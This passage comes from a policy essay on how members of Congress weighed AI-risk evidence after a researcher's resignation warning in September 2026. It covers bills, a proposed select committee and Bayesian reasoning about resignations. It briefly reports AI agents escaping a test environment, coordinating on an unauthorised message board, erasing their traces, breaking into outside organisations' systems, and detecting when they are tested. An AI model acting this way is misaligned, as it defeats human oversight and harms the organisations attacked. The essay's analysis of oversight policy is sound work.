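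This question tests whether legislators know what experts think. Their own beliefs are harder to score, but the trial can check whether those beliefs respond to evidence in both directions. For example, the briefed offices could estimate the chance that AI will carry out all AI research by the end of 2028. Half of them, chosen at random, would then hear that AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, which should raise their estimates. The other half would hear that progress in 2025 was slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, which should lower them. Each office would write down a new estimate and then hear the other finding, so that every office receives both.

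If the two halves diverge, the evidence is having an effect. If both rise by the same amount, the more likely causes are the briefer's manner or the subject itself. With 50 offices in each half, the trial could reliably detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation. It also could not show whether legislators changed their views by the right amount.

Forecasts about the following year would be a stricter test. In the second questionnaire, both groups could give probabilities for ten events that will be settled within twelve months, such as whether an independent evaluator will report another attack by AI agents on an outside company. The organisers would fix the wording in advance and compute Brier scores at the end of the year. The waiting offices will have had their briefing by then, but only after recording their forecasts. A briefing that only made legislators more worried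 would raise their probabilities for alarming events generally, and their scores would improve only if the worry turned out to be justified.

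## A worked case: Congress and the insiders' warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within three days, dozens of members of Congress were calling for action. No researcher had asked members for their estimates of the risk beforehand, and there was no comparison group of members who hadn't heard the news, so the episode cannot show, as a trial could, how much the news changed those estimates. But it left a detailed public record of how legislators reacted when an old warning suddenly became widely known.

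### From the post to the recess

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. According to *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026), he thought avoiding a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

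Two of his former colleagues publicly supported him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior staff were generally more worried than junior staff, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

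Solender reported that the members who then called for action were mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ted Lieu promoted the kill-switch bill he had introduced in July, and Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence. AI companies were also asking for a law. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Some members may have been responding to the lobbying as well as to the resignation.

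On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. The next day the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said that lawmakers had to "act urgently" (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)).

Republican leaders were unmoved. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign, and Johnson planned to spend some of them on a data centre bill. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked him to cancel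 the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead.

### What had come of it by December

The most likely route to a law before 2027 was a Senate bill from the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Coxon's resignation probably sped the bill up rather than causing it, although LaCasse writes that the resignation largely motivated it. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described the bill on 10 September as already in progress, and companies and advocacy groups were by then commenting on a draft. Senators are unlikely to have produced that draft in the two days after the resignation.

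The negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions (Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 11 September, disagreements over how far to go had returned (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

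On the same day, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. In December, the White House said six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Trump had accepted some guardrails two weeks after dismissing them, but Congress could not enforce any of them.

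None of the September bills had become law by early December. The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). In an exit poll cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't separate voters afraid of extinction from those angry about electricity bills.

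### The proposed select committee

Several members wanted new laws and a select committee on AI, which is a committee that a chamber of Congress sets up for a particular subject alongside its permanent ones. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed one in September, and Lieu and Bill Foster led the push for one in the House that could compel witnesses to appear. Jeffries had not decided. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports another proposal from late September.

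The idea came up again after the election, when Sen. John Hickenlooper wrote to the two contenders for Senate majority leader on 19 November, asking for a plan on AI from the first day and suggesting a select committee (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Senate Democrats were still debating the best approach the next day (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, prefers a joint committee of both chambers, which would address AI systems that do AI research (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

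One argument for such a committee is that AI affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and the committees responsible for these areas rarely act together. Another is that it would save staff time. A senior Democrat on a permanent committee told Solender it would be a waste to have staff learn a lot about AI when a select committee could "do that work for me".

This would save effort, but it would make many members' beliefs depend on one panel's choice of witnesses. If the panel heard mostly from one side, members who had left the subject to it would have nobody on their own staff to notice. Some members object because a new panel could take work from their own committees.

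Hickok and Rotenberg want the Senate to hold its discussions in public this time because they think the closed forums of 2023 were a mistake. Closed meetings allow officials to discuss classified tests. However, for a closed briefing in September, Sanders lined up Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. None of the three is known as a sceptic of catastrophic risk.

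### What members could already have known

Congress had plenty of evidence about these dangers before 8 September.

- Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Helen Toner had raised them at Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024.
- Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had estimated the chance of extinction from AI, and Hinton had put it at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).
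- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* almost a year earlier.
- In June 2026 the House science committee had advanced a measure to improve the government's ability to test frontier AI (Rep. Foushee's office (2026)).
- In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic revealed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems, beginning in April. Greg Casar and other members demanded hearings on 10 August, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026).
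- George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan had introduced a bipartisan bill to monitor AI systems that do AI research, citing the July attack (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*).

The date of the Sanders bill is less clear. Hajdari reports that Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 3 September, but a week later Solender quoted Sanders as saying they would introduce it soon. They had probably announced the plan before the warning but not yet filed the text.

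The most useful new information was Hubinger's public statement that Anthropic does not have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Legislators can't check his estimate of extinction risk, but he is well placed to know whether the company has such a plan. A committee could ask Anthropic what is missing.

Hubinger's probability was also new, and members could easily misread it by combining the two posts into "a 10% chance by 2030", a forecast neither man made. Hubinger's 10% covered the ten years to 2036, while Coxon's date was the end of the decade, about 2030.

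Hubinger is very worried compared with other experts. If progress is rapid, the median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel was a 10% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. If AI killed everyone by 2036, at least half of them would die within one five-year period, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must give the panel's event a chance above that 10% median, even though his deadline is 64 years earlier. A member would have failed the comparison with expert opinion either by taking his figure as the view of experts in general or by assuming that he was alone in being so worried.

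Axios points out that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of disaster. Both readings of the number have some merit. Hubinger's estimate rests on an argument about systems nobody has built, while the risk of flying is calculated from past flights. But if he thinks 10% is the right probability, his uncertainty is no reason for a legislator to treat it as zero. A legislator could usefully ask him which result in the next year would lower his estimate to 3%, and which would raise it to 30%.

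### What a resignation can show

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees must stay six months before they own any, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). The company was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Economists call this kind of act a costly signal, which is informative because someone who did not believe the warning would be unlikely to give up so much to make it.

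Marketing is a poor explanation for what Coxon said, given what he gave up. He still has shares in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its value. He may have gained from the attention, since his post drew more than 115 million views, but he could hardly have counted on that. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up nothing comparable. Critics suspected them of hyping their company's product before the listing.

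A personal sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but not how large they think the risk is. People who put the chance of extinction at 2% and people who put it at 60% might both refuse to work on AI. Coxon gave no probability in his post. His sacrifice is even weaker evidence about whether he is right.

Coxon was also not reporting misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about what competition would lead companies to do later. His first-hand evidence was that colleagues privately feared extinction and that models detect when researchers are testing them. Hubinger and Marks backed up the first point, and on 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee much the same as the second.

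A made-up example shows how little one resignation should change a legislator's estimate. Suppose 2,000 researchers work at the leading companies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year if the danger is small, or 3 in 1,000 if it is large. Congress would have heard about whoever resigned, so the relevant chance is that at least one of the 2,000 does. That chance is 86% if the danger is small and 99.8% if it is large, a ratio of only 1.15. A legislator who gave a 2% chance that the danger is large should therefore move to about 2.3%. The ratio would be 3 for a researcher chosen in advance, but nobody chose Coxon in advance.

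The number of resignations would be more informative. With the same assumptions, exactly one in a year would favour the small danger by about 18 to 1, while six would favour the large danger by about 13 to 1. There have been several in recent years, including that of Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic and left in February 2026 with a warning of his own. But no public count of such departures accounts for how many researchers stayed. Those who leave may also influence one another, so six resignations could reflect one idea spreading among friends.

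Anthropic's reputation for caution probably attracts people who already worry about AI. Its employees may have feared extinction before they joined, in which case their agreement is less informative than it looks. An anonymous survey of technical staff at every leading company, including staff who are not worried, would partly solve this problem.

Company records would help more, because outsiders could use them to check specific claims about safety, which they cannot do with a resignation. For example, Anthropic had assured Casar that its normal safeguards would have prevented its three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs.

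### Had Congress been underreacting?

The best argument that Congress had been underreacting rests on two reports about the July attack, one from OpenAI and the other from the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, and does not depend on Coxon's post. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI*, relies on both reports. Hundreds of AI agents had worked together to get out of their test environment. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board and tried to erase the traces of this. OpenAI decided how much the outside investigators could see.

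Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says the episode is no reason to panic, but he asks for compulsory incident reports, guaranteed access for auditors and binding standards for risky internal tests. These measures would make sense even to a legislator who thinks extinction very unlikely, because the attack has already happened and the next one might do more damage.

On this view, Congress should have responded to the attack in July. Members have little time for any one subject, and many had probably never read the reports. The resignation prompted them to look at the evidence. Although the resignation itself was weak evidence, a large reaction to it can be justified if members were responding late to the strong evidence that came before it.

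### Or was it swayed by a vivid story?

The timing is the best evidence for the opposite view. The reports on the July attack contained far more information than Coxon's post, yet the post prompted far more members to speak. Congress was still in recess when members reacted to the post, so the recess doesn't explain the difference. Fortune (2026) called the post the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. With an election eight weeks away, members had good reason to talk about whatever their constituents were reading, whether or not it had changed their own estimates.

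The warning was frightening and hard to test. Axios called such vague warnings impossible to validate, and added in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. That forecast was wrong, and a legislator who had acted on it would have learned to be careful. Even Carson's sober case includes a claim that some agents chose to sacrifice themselves for their "AI civilization", which readers will remember better than his request for audits.

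The senior Democrat who wanted a select committee to do the work was just as unimpressed. "I think he's wrong," the member said of Coxon, adding that people who come with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since most predictions of disaster fail. It justifies giving a warning little weight, but a warning would be a reason to feel safer only if insiders were more likely to give one when the danger is small. A member who applied the rule to every extreme prediction would also ignore a correct one, however good the evidence.

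Other members urged caution without dismissing the danger. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. He had co-sponsored Lieu's kill-switch bill in July, so he evidently thought some catastrophes were worth preparing for. His position changed less in September than those of many colleagues who sounded more alarmed, as one would expect if he had already taken the July attack into account.

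Both sides were overconfident. Johnson said emergency regulation would lose the race to China, without giving a probability or considering rules that would hardly slow anyone down. Greg Landsman, a Democrat, called regulating AI "so straightforward" compared with cutting the deficit, but the Senate talks had stalled less than three weeks later.

The timing suggests that members spoke when they did because of the story, more than because of any new evidence. That does not mean they ended up too worried. Someone who ignored the July attack and was then alarmed by a viral post may have reached a sensible estimate of the risk for poor reasons.

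### Records that would decide between them

The best evidence would be members' own estimates of the risk from before and after 8 September, but none are public. If the warning corrected an earlier neglect, the members who knew least about the July attack should have changed their estimates most, and ended up within the range that experts give. If the story swayed them, those who already knew about the attack should have changed their estimates just as much. The Institute for Security and Technology could repeat its survey of security practitioners, who answered before OpenAI disclosed the attack, but that would measure the effect of the whole summer, not just the resignation, and mostly on people outside Congress.

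Researchers could also count the speeches and written questions about loss of control each month. A sharp peak in September followed by silence would suggest that members were reacting to the news. So far the record is mixed. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for federal testing in October (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026), and Hickenlooper was still writing about catastrophic risk in late November. But most of the investigations that members promised that week concerned Nvidia, whose board had just reinstated its chief executive amid questions about export controls.

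On 1 December a House science subcommittee scheduled a hearing on how AI is improving American lives (House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026)). Republicans chose that subject, and they lose control of the House in January, so their choice is a poor guide to what the next Congress will do. Lasting attention would not prove that members are well calibrated, since people can follow a subject for years and still be wrong about it.

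The proposals' content is easier to assess. Coxon and Hubinger feared AI that improves itself until nobody can control it, and the proposals varied widely in how far they addressed that fear.

| Proposal | When | What it would do about self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch (Lieu and Moran) | July | Keep a way to shut systems down, which helps only if people notice the danger in time |
| Monitoring (Whitesides and Harrigan) | August | Measure how much AI research AI can do, without limiting it |
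| Ban (Sanders and Casar) | September | Outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced development |
| Senate draft (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune) | September | Little, if it stays with the biological and nuclear threats Cruz described |
| Data centre bill (Johnson's plan for the House floor) | September | Nothing |
| Hickenlooper's letter | November | Consider banning AI from improving itself without human direction |

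The Senate negotiators discussed a power to block unsafe models, but it would not fully address the insiders' warnings if it covered only public releases. A company could still use an unreleased model to build a more capable one. The July attack also came from systems that OpenAI was testing internally.

The two proposals that dealt with self-improvement most cautiously, the kill switch and the monitoring bill, both came before Coxon's post and drew on what AI systems had done or could already do. The ban most closely matches his fear, but its supporters would have to justify its much greater drawbacks to members who consider that fear remote. Supporting a bill that matches the danger poorly does not prove that a member was swayed by a story, because legislators often support whichever bill has a chance of passing. To find out, someone would have to ask each sponsor which danger the bill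 would reduce, and by how much.
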